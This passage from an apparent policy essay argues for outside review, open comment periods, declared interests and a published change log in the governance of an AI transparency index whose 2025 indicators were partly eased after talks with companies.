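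Outside reviewers can find ambiguous wording and question the organizers' assumptions. But invited experts, such as those who reviewed the 2025 indicators, may share the organizers' views. Companies can also influence the indicators without being official reviewers. Wan and colleagues say that conversations with companies partly prompted the two design choices that made points easier to earn.

The companies know better than anyone what they can realistically report, so this doesn't show that they had too much influence. But authors and privacy groups might have pushed in the other direction if the team had consulted them as closely. An open comment period would give them the same opportunity, especially if the organizers published each comment with the commenter's name and their own reply. Companies might speak less frankly in public, though, and sorting the comments would take time.

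Reviewers and organizers should declare their interests too. Rishi Bommasani, one leader of the transparency index, also helped write the European code, and the index was designed to follow the Commission's template for training-data summaries. Companies can use much of the same information for both, but any gap in the template may become a gap in the index.

A published record of changes takes little work and should accompany any of the other rules. It should give the old and new wording of each indicator, the reason for the change, and whether the change made the point easier or harder to earn. In their summary on the index's web page, Bommasani and colleagues say that the 2025 edition added indicators and made several harder to satisfy, but they don't mention the changes that made points easier to earn. Companies with low scores could search a full record for excuses, but readers could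 use it to check those excuses. A company that blamed the revision for a ten-point drop would have to identify the changes that caused it.
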